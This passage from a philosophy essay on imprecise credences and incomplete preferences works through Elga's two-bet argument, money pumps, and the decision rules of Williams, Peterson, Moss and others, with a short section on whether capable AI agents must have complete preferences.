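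The worst-case rule is the hardest of the four to justify as a general requirement, because it requires every agent to be cautious. Weirich holds that nothing supports a rule stricter than Caprice if the description of each outcome already includes any risk that the agent minds taking. Caprice and maximality always agree when there are only two options, so an objection based on two-way choices applies to both.

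### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) gives such an argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. A bookmaker offers an agent two bets on H, one right after the other. The agent knows about both bets in advance and learns nothing about H between them. It cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

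Anyone who takes both wins one and loses the other, for a guaranteed profit of $5.

For an agent with a precise credence p in H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent always takes at least one bet.

Now suppose the agent's credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

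| Credence in H | A only | B only | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Taken on its own, bet A has a negative expected value at a credence of 0.8, so Caprice and maximality permit the agent to refuse it. They also permit the agent to refuse bet B, which has a negative expected value at a credence of 0.1. The agent can therefore end up with nothing when it could have had a guaranteed $5. Philosophers often call this a sure loss, although the agent only misses out on a gain.

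Elga considers it obvious that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets. A defender of imprecise credences could prevent this with a stricter rule, such as acting on the midpoint of the range. But a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to an agent whose range is 0.1 to 0.8. Evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 seems too thin to justify a price of exactly $45. Elga also rejects several subtler rules and concludes that rational credences are always precise. Sarah Moss and Williams respond with accounts on which an agent's choices help settle its attitude.

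### Looking ahead

At first sight, the worst-case rule does even worse than Caprice, because it requires the agent to refuse each bet when considered alone. But Elga's agent knows that B is coming, and several philosophers have pointed out that this changes the result. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the reasoning:

1. If the agent has taken A, then taking B as well guarantees 5, while refusing B has a worst case of −5. It will take B.
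2. If the agent has refused A, then taking B has a worst case of −7.5, while refusing B guarantees 0. It will refuse B.
3. So when the agent decides about A, it is really choosing between a certain 5 and a certain 0. It takes A, and then B.

Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that this works for any range of credences. An agent that follows the worst-case rule will take at least one bet, provided it remembers its choices and knows that its credences will stay the same and that it will choose rationally later. Chandler also proves that the same foresight does not guarantee this for agents that follow Caprice or maximality. Those rules leave the choice about B open, so an agent deciding about A cannot work out what it will do next.

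Bradley (2019) says in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that Elga has since conceded the point about the worst-case rule. But Bradley thinks the rule is too precise, because it gives a complete ranking of the options and so removes the suspended judgement that imprecise credences were supposed to represent. The rule can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose Mara can either take 4 for certain or bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads. The bet is worth 5 on every function, so she bets. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether H is true then offers to tell her whether the two match, meaning heads with H true or tails with H false. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly if H is true, so her credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. If they don't match, it spreads over the same range. In either case the worst-case value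 of the bet drops to 3 and she settles for 4, so by her own rule she would do better to ask her friend not to tell her.

Mahtani objects more generally to replies that depend on foresight. People with imprecise credences bet on a whim, as in the example of the neighbour's sardines. If they cannot predict how they will respond to B, they can't use that prediction to decide about A. An agent that reliably applied the worst-case rule could make the prediction, but it would not show the wavering that led philosophers to attribute imprecise credences to people. Mahtani thinks the real challenge is to explain why betting behaviour that is normally unstable becomes orderly when someone offers these two bets.

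### Judging the sequence

Weatherson responds by evaluating sequences of choices as well as single choices. An agent may refuse either bet, but may not refuse A and then B, because no function ranks that sequence best. On every function, taking both bets is worth $5 more than refusing both.

Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. The bookmaker offers her bet B, on which she will win $15 or lose $10 depending on whether it rains. In one version of the story she has just refused bet A, and in the other she never heard of A. Her beliefs are the same in both versions. On Weatherson's view, refusing B would make her irrational only if she had already refused A. Elga thinks rationality cannot make different demands on her when the choices are alike in every respect she cares about.

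This is a serious objection, because by the time Sally considers B, she can no longer get the guaranteed $5, only nothing or a gamble. Theorists of "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational agent should sometimes stick to an earlier plan anyway, since agents who do so fare better by their own standards. Elga replies that if Sally does not mind breaking her plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sally's plans, unlike mirrors, affect how much money she ends up with.

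Anyone who defends evaluating choices as sequences also has to say which choices belong to the same sequence. In one of Mahtani's examples, a bookmaker offers someone a pair of bets at ten o'clock, cancels them after losing the betting slips, and offers the same pair again at five past. A person with an imprecise credence might accept both bets at ten and refuse both five minutes later without being irrational. Mahtani suggests that choices might form a sequence only if the agent expects to make them all or sees them as parts of one larger action.

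### Rinard's reply and the urn

Rinard's theory avoids the problem about Sally. The functions that permit refusing A give H a probability of 0.6 or above, and those that permit refusing B give it 0.4 or below. It is therefore indeterminate whether the agent may refuse A, and likewise for B. But no function permits both refusals, so refusing both is determinately impermissible. An agent that refuses both has determinately made at least one impermissible choice, though it is indeterminate which one. The status of refusing B is the same whether or not the bookmaker offered A first, so Sally is under the same rational requirements in both versions of her story.

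The disadvantage is that the theory gives little guidance. An agent that asks whether it may refuse A learns only that there is no fact of the matter.

Bradley argues that the theory also forbids choices that many people find reasonable. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, each of them blue or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone makes two choices, which depend on separate draws from the urn, with the marble put back in between:

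- a prize of 1 if the marble is red, or the same prize if it is blue;
- a prize of 1 if the marble is not blue, or the same prize if it is not red.

Many people bet on "red" and then on "not red", because they know the chances of winning are one in three and two in three. The chances of winning the other bets depend on the unknown number of blue marbles. This preference for known chances, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, is a standard reason for introducing imprecise credences.

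Functions that give blue a probability below one third favour "red" and then "not blue", while those that give it a probability above one third favour "blue" and then "not red". Only the function that puts blue at exactly one third permits the popular pair of choices, because the two options in each choice then tie. Bradley argues that this tie is not enough, since a slightly bigger prize for blue would break it and people who dislike unknown chances would still bet on red. Under Rinard's theory, that pattern is determinately impermissible.

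The popular pair of bets closely resembles ticket S. The pair's total expected value is exactly 1 on every function. Some other pair does better on nearly every function, but which one depends on the proportion of blue marbles. People who consider S a sensible choice are therefore likely to find Bradley's example convincing, while anyone who agrees with Levi that S is a mistake has some reason to think the popular pair is a mistake too. Bradley admits that the experimental evidence on how people choose is mixed, and that theories with precise credences cannot justify the popular pattern either.

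### Is refusing both bets irrational?

Elga offers no further argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and instead invites the reader to imagine an agent doing it. Chandler considers whether the claim follows from the almost undisputed principle that an agent should never choose an option when another is better in every possible state. The claim doesn't follow, because the agent decides about A first and then, separately, about B, so it never faces a choice between taking both bets and taking neither.

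Levi accepts that an agent may refuse both gambles. Walley had worried about similar cases, and Levi replied that an agent expecting two gambles should consider them together and take both, while an agent that does not expect the second is not at fault. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They hold that a theory is defective if it requires an agent to accept a sure loss, but not if it merely permits a series of choices that leads to one.

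This seems right as a defence of the rules, but it leaves a practical problem. Elga's agent does expect both bets, so Levi's advice is to plan. All four rules forbid the plan of refusing both bets, because taking both is better on every function. Caprice allows the plan of taking only B, because that plan is best on functions that give H a probability of at least 0.6. But once the agent has refused A, Caprice also permits it to refuse B, so planning protects the agent only if it carries out the plan.

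### The money pump against incomplete preferences

A similar argument against incomplete preferences involves no probabilities. Suppose Mara, in her choice of career, has a job offer in law with the small raise, and someone offers her two swaps.

1. She can exchange law with the raise for music. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. She can then exchange music for law without the raise. She has no preference between these either, so she may accept again.

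She ends up in the career she started with, but without the raise. She is worse off than if she had refused both swaps, on every weighting of income and enjoyment that her attitudes allow.

This is a money pump, like the one that takes 30 cents from the stamp collector with cyclical preferences. But the stamp collector wants each swap, so her preferences cause the loss, while Mara's only fail to prevent it. If Mara tossed a coin for each swap, she would lose the raise a quarter of the time. The exploiter could also repeat the trick with lower and lower law salaries. With the earlier numbers for her careers, this could reduce her income figure from 10.5 to about 8.3, at which point she would definitely prefer to stay in music. The exploiter could then start offering slightly worse music careers as well.

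Mara can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may still swap law with the raise for music. When she is then offered law without the raise in exchange for music, she keeps music, because she has already turned down law with the raise, which was better. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she has no preference between music and law without the raise.

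The policy also works for Elga's bets, if "turned down" covers everything the agent could have had by choosing differently. An agent that has refused A has turned down the chance to take both bets and gain $5. Refusing B as well would leave it with nothing, which is worse than gaining $5, so the policy requires it to take B.

To follow the policy, Mara must remember her past choices, and the policy must also allow for surprises. If the music job falls through after she has turned down the raise, she should take law without the raise instead of going unemployed. A sensible version of the policy would therefore apply only while she still has an acceptable alternative. She might also regret that her past choices restrict her later ones. After the first swap, she will behave as though she had preferred music to law with the raise, even if it was indeterminate which she preferred when she chose.

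### Must capable agents have complete preferences?

Some writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises the expected value of a single utility function. They reason that any other agent would be open to sure losses, and that a capable agent would notice this weakness and remove it. They often support this argument with "coherence theorems", which link rational-looking behaviour to expected utility.

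The best-known theorems, von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, assume complete preferences, so citing them as proof that agents must have such preferences would be circular. The money pump is meant to show, without that assumption, that agents with incomplete preferences lose out. But Mara can avoid the loss without completing her preferences, so the money pump shows only that such agents need to keep track of what they have turned down.

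In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived completeness, the condition that an agent ranks all outcomes, from other conditions. One of these conditions requires an agent facing any finite tree of successive decisions to choose at each point as if the tree had started there. Mara's policy violates this requirement, because her response to an offer of law without the raise depends on what she turned down before. Elga relied on the same principle in the example of Sally.

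The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a capable agent must ignore the options it has already turned down, and it is hard to see why it must. Keeping track of past choices is useful and never requires Mara to give up an option she prefers. Elga could still insist that a perfectly rational agent has no reason to follow Mara's policy once the better option has gone. But Mara has no reason to abandon it either, because following it only ever means choosing between options that her preferences leave open. To answer the claim about capable agents, it is enough that they can follow the policy, even if rationality does not require them to.

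Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is a bigger problem for maximality. It implies that if there are finitely many states and an agent can randomise, any plan that is not best on any probability function has an alternative that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, tossing a coin to choose between L and R has an expected payoff of 5 whether H is true or false, while ticket S pays 4. This is a good reason to apply something like Caprice to whole plans, but not to have one precise credence, because an agent can choose a plan that is best on one function today and a plan that is best on another in an unrelated decision tomorrow. *Should you go with your best guess?* points out that even if someone's behaviour fits expected utility theory with a certain probability function, that function need not describe what the person believes.

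Agents with incomplete preferences are therefore not bound to be exploited, which matters to researchers who have proposed designing AI to have such preferences. This doesn't show that capable agents will have incomplete preferences, since training might produce complete ones for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

### Acting without a best guess

An agent that can avoid sure losses might still do better to settle on a best guess and act on it. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against always doing so. In DiGiovanni's view, the common claim that precise beliefs lead to better decisions is circular if "better" means higher expected utility according to some precise beliefs.

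Contrary to another common argument, having to choose in the end does not mean that the choice reveals a hidden credence, because people can choose for reasons other than the expected total consequences. If the functions disagree about which of two projects will do more good in the long run, someone might pick one because it keeps a promise or avoids wronging anybody. DiGiovanni also suggests spending more time on how to decide under such uncertainty, which seems at least as sensible as picking an arbitrary number. The number that someone would give under threat need not be what they believe.

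An agent could also reach a single number by giving each function a weight and taking the average, but whatever left it undecided between the functions will often leave it undecided between the weights. Even equal weights depend on how one describes the possibilities. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a unit is 1/2 if every side length is equally likely, but 1/4 if every face area is equally likely.

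The strongest evidence for precise guesses comes from forecasting. The best forecasters give exact probabilities for geopolitical events and do much better than chance. Gregory Lewis argues that this should give us some confidence in our guesses about which actions are better, since forming them is a similar task. DiGiovanni responds that imprecise forecasts aren't random, so beating chance does not show that precise forecasts are better than imprecise ones. There is also no direct evidence that good geopolitical forecasters are accurate about the far future. And a decision usually depends on many uncertain quantities, so moderate imprecision about each can leave its expected value very imprecise. The forecasting record is a good reason to use narrower ranges on questions like those the forecasters answered, but a much weaker reason to reduce every range to a single point.

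DiGiovanni starts from maximality rather than a best guess, but one objection to maximality is that it permits too much. Andreas Mogensen compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the bednets. But bednets may also increase population growth, which would affect natural resources, wild animals, innovation and perhaps the risk of human extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits either donation. Some philosophers see this as a reason to reject indeterminate beliefs altogether. Vasco Grilo draws a similar conclusion from Elga's argument in a July 2026 forum post sharing *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. But even if Elga is right that rational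 credences are precise, his argument doesn't determine which precise credences a donor should have about population growth.

DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. For example, no reasonable probability function makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to use the pavement. The strange results appear only when someone tries to weigh all the consequences of an act, for everyone and for all time, so DiGiovanni attributes them to the ambition of that goal, not to the decision rule. DiGiovanni also thinks it would be motivated reasoning to make our beliefs more precise just because we dislike what follows from imprecise ones.

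This is a good defence of maximality for agents with local goals. It is weaker for someone who cares about all the consequences, since even stepping into the road affects the distant future, and the functions may disagree about those effects too. Caprice would not help with the two charities, because it permits the same choices as maximality whenever there are only two options. The worst-case rule would usually choose between them, but only by judging each charity solely by the function that gives it the lowest value.

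## Accounts on which acting settles the preference or belief

Caprice and its rivals take an indeterminate attitude as given and specify which acts it permits. Some philosophers connect attitudes and acts more closely. Martin Peterson treats an indeterminate preference as uncertainty about what one will choose. Williams holds that each choice rules out some ways of making an indeterminate attitude precise, and may even give the agent a new belief.

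### Preferences as predictions of one's own choice

Someone at a bar may know exactly how Fanta and Coca-Cola taste and still be unable to say which she wants. Luce thought such a person has a true preference but fails to detect it. Peterson, in *Om velighet*, a Swedish essay on indecision, objects that nobody could ever observe this hidden preference. Even if she firmly picks Fanta one day, her taste may have changed in the meantime. Indecision also comes in degrees, whereas a hidden preference either favours Fanta or doesn't. One could reply that she is more or less confident about her hidden preference, and Peterson's only answer is that this makes the theory complicated.

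On Peterson's own account, there is no fact about which drink she prefers, but there is a fact about which she will choose. The less certain her choice, the more indecisive she is. Peterson writes x >ₚ y when the agent's probability of choosing x over y is p. If p is close to 1 or 0, she is hardly indecisive at all. The probabilities combine by a formula that follows from Luce's model of noisy choice. If x >ₚ y and y >_q z, then the probability of choosing x over z is

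r = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This formula conflicts with the sweetening test. Suppose Mara is equally likely to choose law or music, and has a 99% chance of choosing law with a small raise over law without it. The formula then gives her a 99% chance of choosing law with the raise over music. But if her preference is vague or has a gap, a small raise should barely affect her choice between law and music. Peterson treats Luce's condition as a requirement of rationality, which implies that someone who still wavered after the raise would be irrational.

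Peterson also offers a version with ranges of probabilities, in which x and y are fully incomparable if every probability from 0 to 1 that the agent will choose x is equally reasonable. The agent is indifferent between them only if that probability is exactly 0.5 and a slight improvement to x makes the agent certain to choose it. The second condition is the sweetening test again, and it can be informative only if the formula for single probabilities does not apply to indecisive agents.

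Peterson's decision rule represents an indecisive person as two people with different tastes. Each has a utility function, weighted by the probability that the indecisive person will choose that way. Suppose the probability of choosing Fanta over Coca-Cola is 0.7. The function that favours Fanta then has a weight of 0.7 and assigns 10 to Fanta and 6 to Coca-Cola. The other has a weight of 0.3 and assigns 5 to Fanta and 7 to Coca-Cola.

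Fanta: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5

Coca-Cola: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3

Caprice would permit either drink, because each is best on one of the functions. Peterson's rule ranks Fanta higher, and someone who picks Coca-Cola has reason to be dissatisfied with her choice. Peterson leaves open how far these totals can guide a decision, as opposed to evaluating it.

The rule needs a way to compare the two functions' scales. Multiplying every number in the second function by 5 changes none of the preferences it describes, because utilities of this kind have no natural unit. But it changes the totals to 14.5 for Fanta and 14.7 for Coca-Cola, which reverses the ranking. Without some reason to prefer one scale, the rule doesn't determine which drink is better.

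### Can an agent predict what it is deciding?

Peterson's account also requires an agent to have probabilities for its own choices while it is still deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that such probabilities are useless, a view known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Spohn's argument relies on de Finetti's idea that bets measure probabilities. Suppose Mara values music 5 units of utility more than law, and someone offers her tickets that pay out if she chooses law. She would refuse to pay 1 for a prize of 3, because a gain of 2 isn't enough to make law worth choosing, but she would pay 20 for a prize of 30, because a gain of 10 is. She accepts the ticket with the worse odds and refuses the one with the better odds, so the bets do not measure any stable probability that she will choose law.

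Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose this time that Mara prefers law.

1. Someone offers her a ticket that pays S if she chooses law. She can buy it and then choose law, so she should be willing to pay any price up to S.
2. If her betting reveals her probabilities, she is therefore certain that she will choose law.
3. If she is certain of that, she no longer regards music as a serious possibility, so it isn't one of her options.

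By this reasoning, every remaining option is one that a rational agent might choose, so a theory of rational choice has none to rule out. Levi claims only that probabilities for one's own acts are not useful in deliberation, not that they are incoherent.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz challenges both arguments. Spohn seems to assume that the agent is certain to act rationally. Levi infers that Mara is willing to buy the ticket from her willingness to buy it and choose law. But if she has any doubt that she will choose law, she should not pay the full price S, because she could lose money and cannot gain any. Levi replies that buying the ticket and choosing law is a single option under her control, so she cannot doubt that she will choose law if she takes it.

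Levi's reply does little to answer Peterson, because an indecisive person may well doubt that she will carry out the second half of such a plan. Rabinowicz also raises a problem about timing. Yesterday Mara might have estimated, from good evidence, how likely she was to choose law today. She still has that evidence and remembers the estimate, so it is hard to see why she must give it up when she starts to deliberate. Perhaps she keeps the estimate but sets it aside while choosing.

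Peterson compares Spohn's problem to measuring the temperature of coffee with a thermometer straight from the freezer. The measurement affects the result, but one can reduce the effect by using bets too small to change the decision. This works when one option is better by a definite amount, because the bets can be kept below that amount. An indecisive agent may have no such amount, so the method is least reliable for the people the theory describes.

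*Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates two views of one's own future using the case of someone who lets neuroscientists control her thoughts through an implanted chip. When the scientists tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, she can predict the walk from evidence, whereas a decision to walk would rest on her reasons for walking. This shows that prediction and decision are different, but an agent could still do both at once. Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the thesis that agents cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating, and suggests many uses for such probabilities.

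Even if Levi is right, other people can assign probabilities to an agent's choices. A drinks company needs such probabilities to decide how much Fanta to make. Researchers can likewise estimate how often a language model will choose A over B. A 60/40 split could have several explanations besides an indeterminate preference.

### Alpha chooses at random

Williams develops a different account from the case of Alpha, who must answer the broker before he enters the Cabinet, although it is indeterminate whether he is Omega, the man who would get the money. His utilities on the two sharpenings were:

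| Option | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose the broker could repeat the offer many times, wiping Alpha's memory in between. Alpha might always invest, always reject, or invest only when Omega's reward is above some threshold. He might also be inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the same offer. Williams argues that inconstancy could be rational by eliminating the alternatives. Alpha would be acting as though Omega were definitely someone else if he rejected every offer, however large, and as though Omega were definitely himself if he accepted every offer. Williams thinks a threshold makes sense only if Alpha is merely ignorant of whether Omega is him or if truth comes in degrees, and the account assumes neither.

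Caprice permits Alpha to invest or reject, but it also permits him to invest every time. Williams therefore adds a rule called Randomize, which requires the agent to choose each option with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If the two sharpenings have equal weight, Alpha has a 50% chance of investing.

The rule runs into trouble if, after Alpha invests, the broker offers to return half his money in exchange for cancelling the contract. Alpha could then afford a mediocre party, and Omega would get nothing. Cancelling is worth +5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if he isn't, while keeping the contract is worth +100 or −100. Alpha should therefore keep the contract on the sharpening where he is Omega and cancel it on the one where he isn't. If he chooses at random both times, he has a one in four chance of investing and then cancelling, which leaves him 5 units worse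 off on either sharpening than if he had rejected the original offer.

### Keeping a record

Williams prevents this loss by having the agent keep a record of sharpenings, which at first contains all of them. Whenever the agent acts, the agent strikes out every sharpening on which that act was wrong, and the remaining sharpenings set the chances for its next choice. If Alpha invests, he strikes out the sharpening on which he is not Omega. Cancelling the contract is wrong on the only sharpening left, so he keeps the contract.

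With more sharpenings, the agent's earlier choices leave more to chance. Suppose an agent must decide whether to do A and then whether to do B, and doing both would bring a sure loss. Of ten equally weighted sharpenings, three favour doing only A, two favour doing only B and five favour doing neither.

1. The agent does A with a chance of 3/10. If it does, only the three sharpenings that favour A alone remain, so it will not do B.
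2. If it does not do A, seven sharpenings remain, two of which favour B. It then does B with a chance of 2/7.
3. The overall chance of doing only B is 7/10 × 2/7 = 2/10, which matches the original share of sharpenings.

The agent never does both. Its chances are the same as if it had picked one sharpening at random at the start and followed it throughout, but it doesn't have to do this.

Williams applies the same arithmetic to judgements about colour. In the example, 99 borderline patches run gradually from red to orange, with 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. Someone who sees only patch 91 has a 9% chance of calling it red. But someone who has just called patches 1 to 90 red has ruled out all but ten of the lines, and nine of those make patch 91 red, so the chance is now 90%. This fits the pressure people feel to keep saying "red" when each patch looks just like the one before.

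The prediction is less accurate once people switch from "red" to "not red", because they often then reclassify the last few patches as not red too. A permanent record would not allow this, and Williams acknowledges that the basic model doesn't explain it. Human judgements seem to depend on earlier ones, but less strictly than a permanent record would require.

The record resembles Mara's policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down, which protected her from the money pump. That policy restricts her acts without changing her preferences. The record can be understood in the same way, but Williams also considers a stronger interpretation, on which the agent changes its mind.

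### Elga's delay puzzle

Elga, commenting on an earlier version of Williams's paper, found a case in which the record is not enough. The broker also lets Alpha take a few extra dollars, worth 1 unit of utility, and make the same choice five minutes later. Waiting looks obviously right, since Alpha can still invest or reject and will have more money either way.

But Alpha knows that he will then choose at random. Even Levi allows agents to predict their later choices, so Alpha can use this knowledge to work out the value of waiting:

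- If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56.
- If he is not Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94.

On one sharpening, investing now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 56. On the other, rejecting now is worth −90 and waiting is worth −94. Waiting is not best on either sharpening, so Williams's rules forbid it.

Alpha could avoid the problem by deciding now what he will do in five minutes. Waiting and then investing is worth 101 if he is Omega, and waiting and then rejecting is worth −89 if he isn't, so each sharpening favours some plan that begins with waiting. But waiting might instead give him a chance of a much better offer that depends on, say, a vote at the United Nations, and he would then need a plan for each result. Real agents cannot plan for every such possibility, and Williams thinks a theory of choice should give them advice they can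 follow.

Williams finds two answers that do not require Alpha to make such plans himself. One supposes that each sharpening comes with a plan for every situation that might arise. To find out whether he may wait, Alpha only needs to check what these plans prescribe for the present choice, and both prescribe waiting. He can leave later choices open and rule out plans as he acts, while his beliefs stay as unsettled as before.

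The drawback of the planning answer is that it gives no reason to reject the calculation that made waiting look wrong. People ordinarily decide whether to wait by considering how they are likely to act afterwards. Alpha correctly estimates that he is as likely to invest as to reject, but on the planning answer he must disregard that estimate.

The other answer, mind-making, changes the estimate of what waiting is worth. Williams suggests that if it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate whether Alpha should believe that he is. Alpha assumes that he will act rationally in five minutes. On the sharpening where he is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so he is certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the sharpening where he is not Omega, he is certain that he will reject, and waiting is worth −89.

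| Option | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait, expecting to choose at random | +56 | −94 |
| Wait, expecting to choose rationally | +101 | −89 |

Waiting is now best on both sharpenings. When Alpha finally invests, he assumes that doing so was rational. This rules out the sharpening on which investing was irrational, so he comes to believe that he is Omega. He has made up his mind about an indeterminate matter, and he knows that he did so arbitrarily.

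This answer keeps the ordinary method of calculating expected utility, but it has a serious drawback. On each sharpening, Alpha is certain what he will do, even though he knows there is a 50% chance that he will invest. Williams defends this as a special case in which the assumption of rationality gives Alpha information beyond the known chances. But Alpha's only ground for that assumption is that he intends to be rational, and he also knows that his choice will be random. His intention seems to give him no reason to expect a random choice to be rational, and so no good reason to treat the result as evidence about who he is.

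The planning answer seems safer because it requires Alpha only to coordinate his acts. Williams finds mind-making attractive but does not want the whole model to depend on it. Alpha would make the same choices in these examples under either interpretation, so his behaviour would not show whether he had formed a new belief or was just keeping track of what he had done.

### Why Alpha may not toss a coin

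Suppose Alpha cannot wait, but the broker will pay him the same few dollars to let a fair coin decide. Tossing the coin gives him the same outcomes with the same chances as waiting and choosing at random. It is worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't. Alpha would have no later decision to make, so neither answer to the delay puzzle changes these figures, and he is not permitted to toss the coin.

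Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to randomise. Someone choosing between two equally good cupcakes can just take one. She chooses at random in the sense that nothing disposed her in advance to take that cupcake instead of the other. Choosing to randomise, for example by tossing a coin, would be a third option, and no better than just taking a cupcake.

If Alpha chooses at random to invest, he strikes out the sharpening on which investing was wrong and will refuse to cancel when the broker returns. If he instead invests because of a coin toss, the act he chose was tossing the coin. The toss favoured neither sharpening, so he has no reason to strike out either one and may still cancel the contract at a loss.

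This explains how the two methods can lead to different results over a series of choices. It is less convincing as a reason to reject the coin when there will be no later choice. Alpha then gives up a sure gain of money to decide for himself. Williams calls this bias towards first-person decisions intriguing and puzzling, but sees no argument that it is wrong.

### The refusal to hedge

The model also rules out compromise. Suppose a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a hospital can provide excellent but expensive treatment, mediocre but cheap treatment, or none. If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could be a sensible way to balance the risks. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the excellent treatment is best on the sharpening where the patient is alive, and no treatment is best on the sharpening where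 the patient is dead. The cheap treatment is best on neither, so the model rules it out.

Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, contrasts indeterminacy with uncertainty, using a well-known example. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and doing nothing kills one. A rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in should do nothing, even though blocking the miners' shaft would certainly be better. This reasoning doesn't carry over to indeterminacy, because an act that is wrong on every sharpening is simply wrong.

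The same holds for beliefs. Suppose a bag contains a patch that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. If the borderline shade counts as red, one should be certain that the patch is red, and if it doesn't, one's credence should be 0.5. A credence of 0.75 is therefore wrong on both sharpenings of "red", though it might seem a reasonable compromise.

Acting on either sharpening is permissible only in a weak sense. Someone who takes no side on the indeterminate question cannot criticise Alpha for investing, because the criticism would be correct on only one sharpening. Williams compares this to decriminalising an act without making it legal.

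The ban on hedging depends on there being no intermediate sharpenings. In the earlier example, Mara's weight on income could take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose she could also work as a lawyer for an orchestra, which scores 7.6 for income and 6.6 for enjoyment. At a weight of 0.5 this career scores 7.1, while law and music each score 7, so Caprice permits the compromise. If only the weights 0.4 and 0.6 were admissible, Caprice would forbid the compromise, because music is better at 0.4 and law is better at 0.6. Indeterminacy alone therefore does not rule out compromise. It is ruled out in Alpha's case because he either is or isn't Omega on each sharpening, and no sharpening lies in between.

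### Changing one's mind without new evidence

On Sarah Moss's account of credal dilemmas, an agent's choices also depend on more than its imprecise credence. In a moral dilemma, someone may feel bound by two conflicting duties and act by identifying with one of them. Moss suggests that an agent with an imprecise credence can similarly identify with one of the precise credences in its set. Its choices should then maximise expected utility according to that credence.

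This gives a more detailed verdict on Elga's two bets, which guarantee a profit to anyone who takes both. An agent that identifies with a high credence in H may refuse bet A. If it still identifies with that credence when bet B arrives, it must take B. But if it has since come to identify with a low credence, it may refuse B as well. It then misses a guaranteed $5, although it acted each time on the view it held.

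Critics of imprecise credences may think the agent's change of mind is irrational, since the agent has learned nothing new about H and beliefs should respond to evidence. Moss can answer that people who reconsider a moral dilemma often change sides without learning any new facts, and we don't always call them irrational. The analogy is plausible when the evidence leaves both views open. It would not justify moving to a credence outside the agent's set.

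Williams's record and Moss's account differ on whether the agent may change back. Once Alpha has struck out a sharpening, he no longer acts on it, whereas Moss's agent can return to a view it had set aside and can therefore lose out repeatedly. Moss's account is a more natural description of real people, who do have second thoughts, but an agent that wants to avoid losses needs some further reason to limit its changes of mind. It would also help to know what distinguishes a real change of mind from inconsistency. If refusing both bets were enough to show that the agent had changed its mind, no one could ever be faulted on Moss's account.

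### When every precise credence undermines itself

An agent can't always resolve indeterminacy by making up its mind. Catrin Campbell-Moore studies cases in which adopting any precise credence gives the agent a reason to abandon it. For example, suppose Mara knows that if her credence that she will pass an audition is below 0.5, she will worry, practise hard and have a 90% chance of passing. She also knows that if it is 0.5 or above, she will relax and have a 10% chance.

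No numerical credence that Mara could have would match her resulting chance. If her credence is 0.1, she should realise that her chance is 0.9 and raise her credence to match. But a credence of 0.9 lowers her chance to 0.1, and so does a credence of 0.5.

Campbell-Moore proposes that the agent's credence should be indeterminate. The proposal adapts a method that the philosopher Saul Kripke developed for sentences such as "this sentence is not true" and combines it with supervaluation.

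1. Start with every credence from 0 to 1 as a possible sharpening.
2. For each one, find the credence that Mara ought to have if that sharpening were correct. The answer is 0.9 for every number below 0.5 and 0.1 for all the others.
3. Keep only these answers, 0.1 and 0.9, and repeat the process. The credence 0.1 leads to 0.9, and 0.9 leads to 0.1, so the same two numbers remain.

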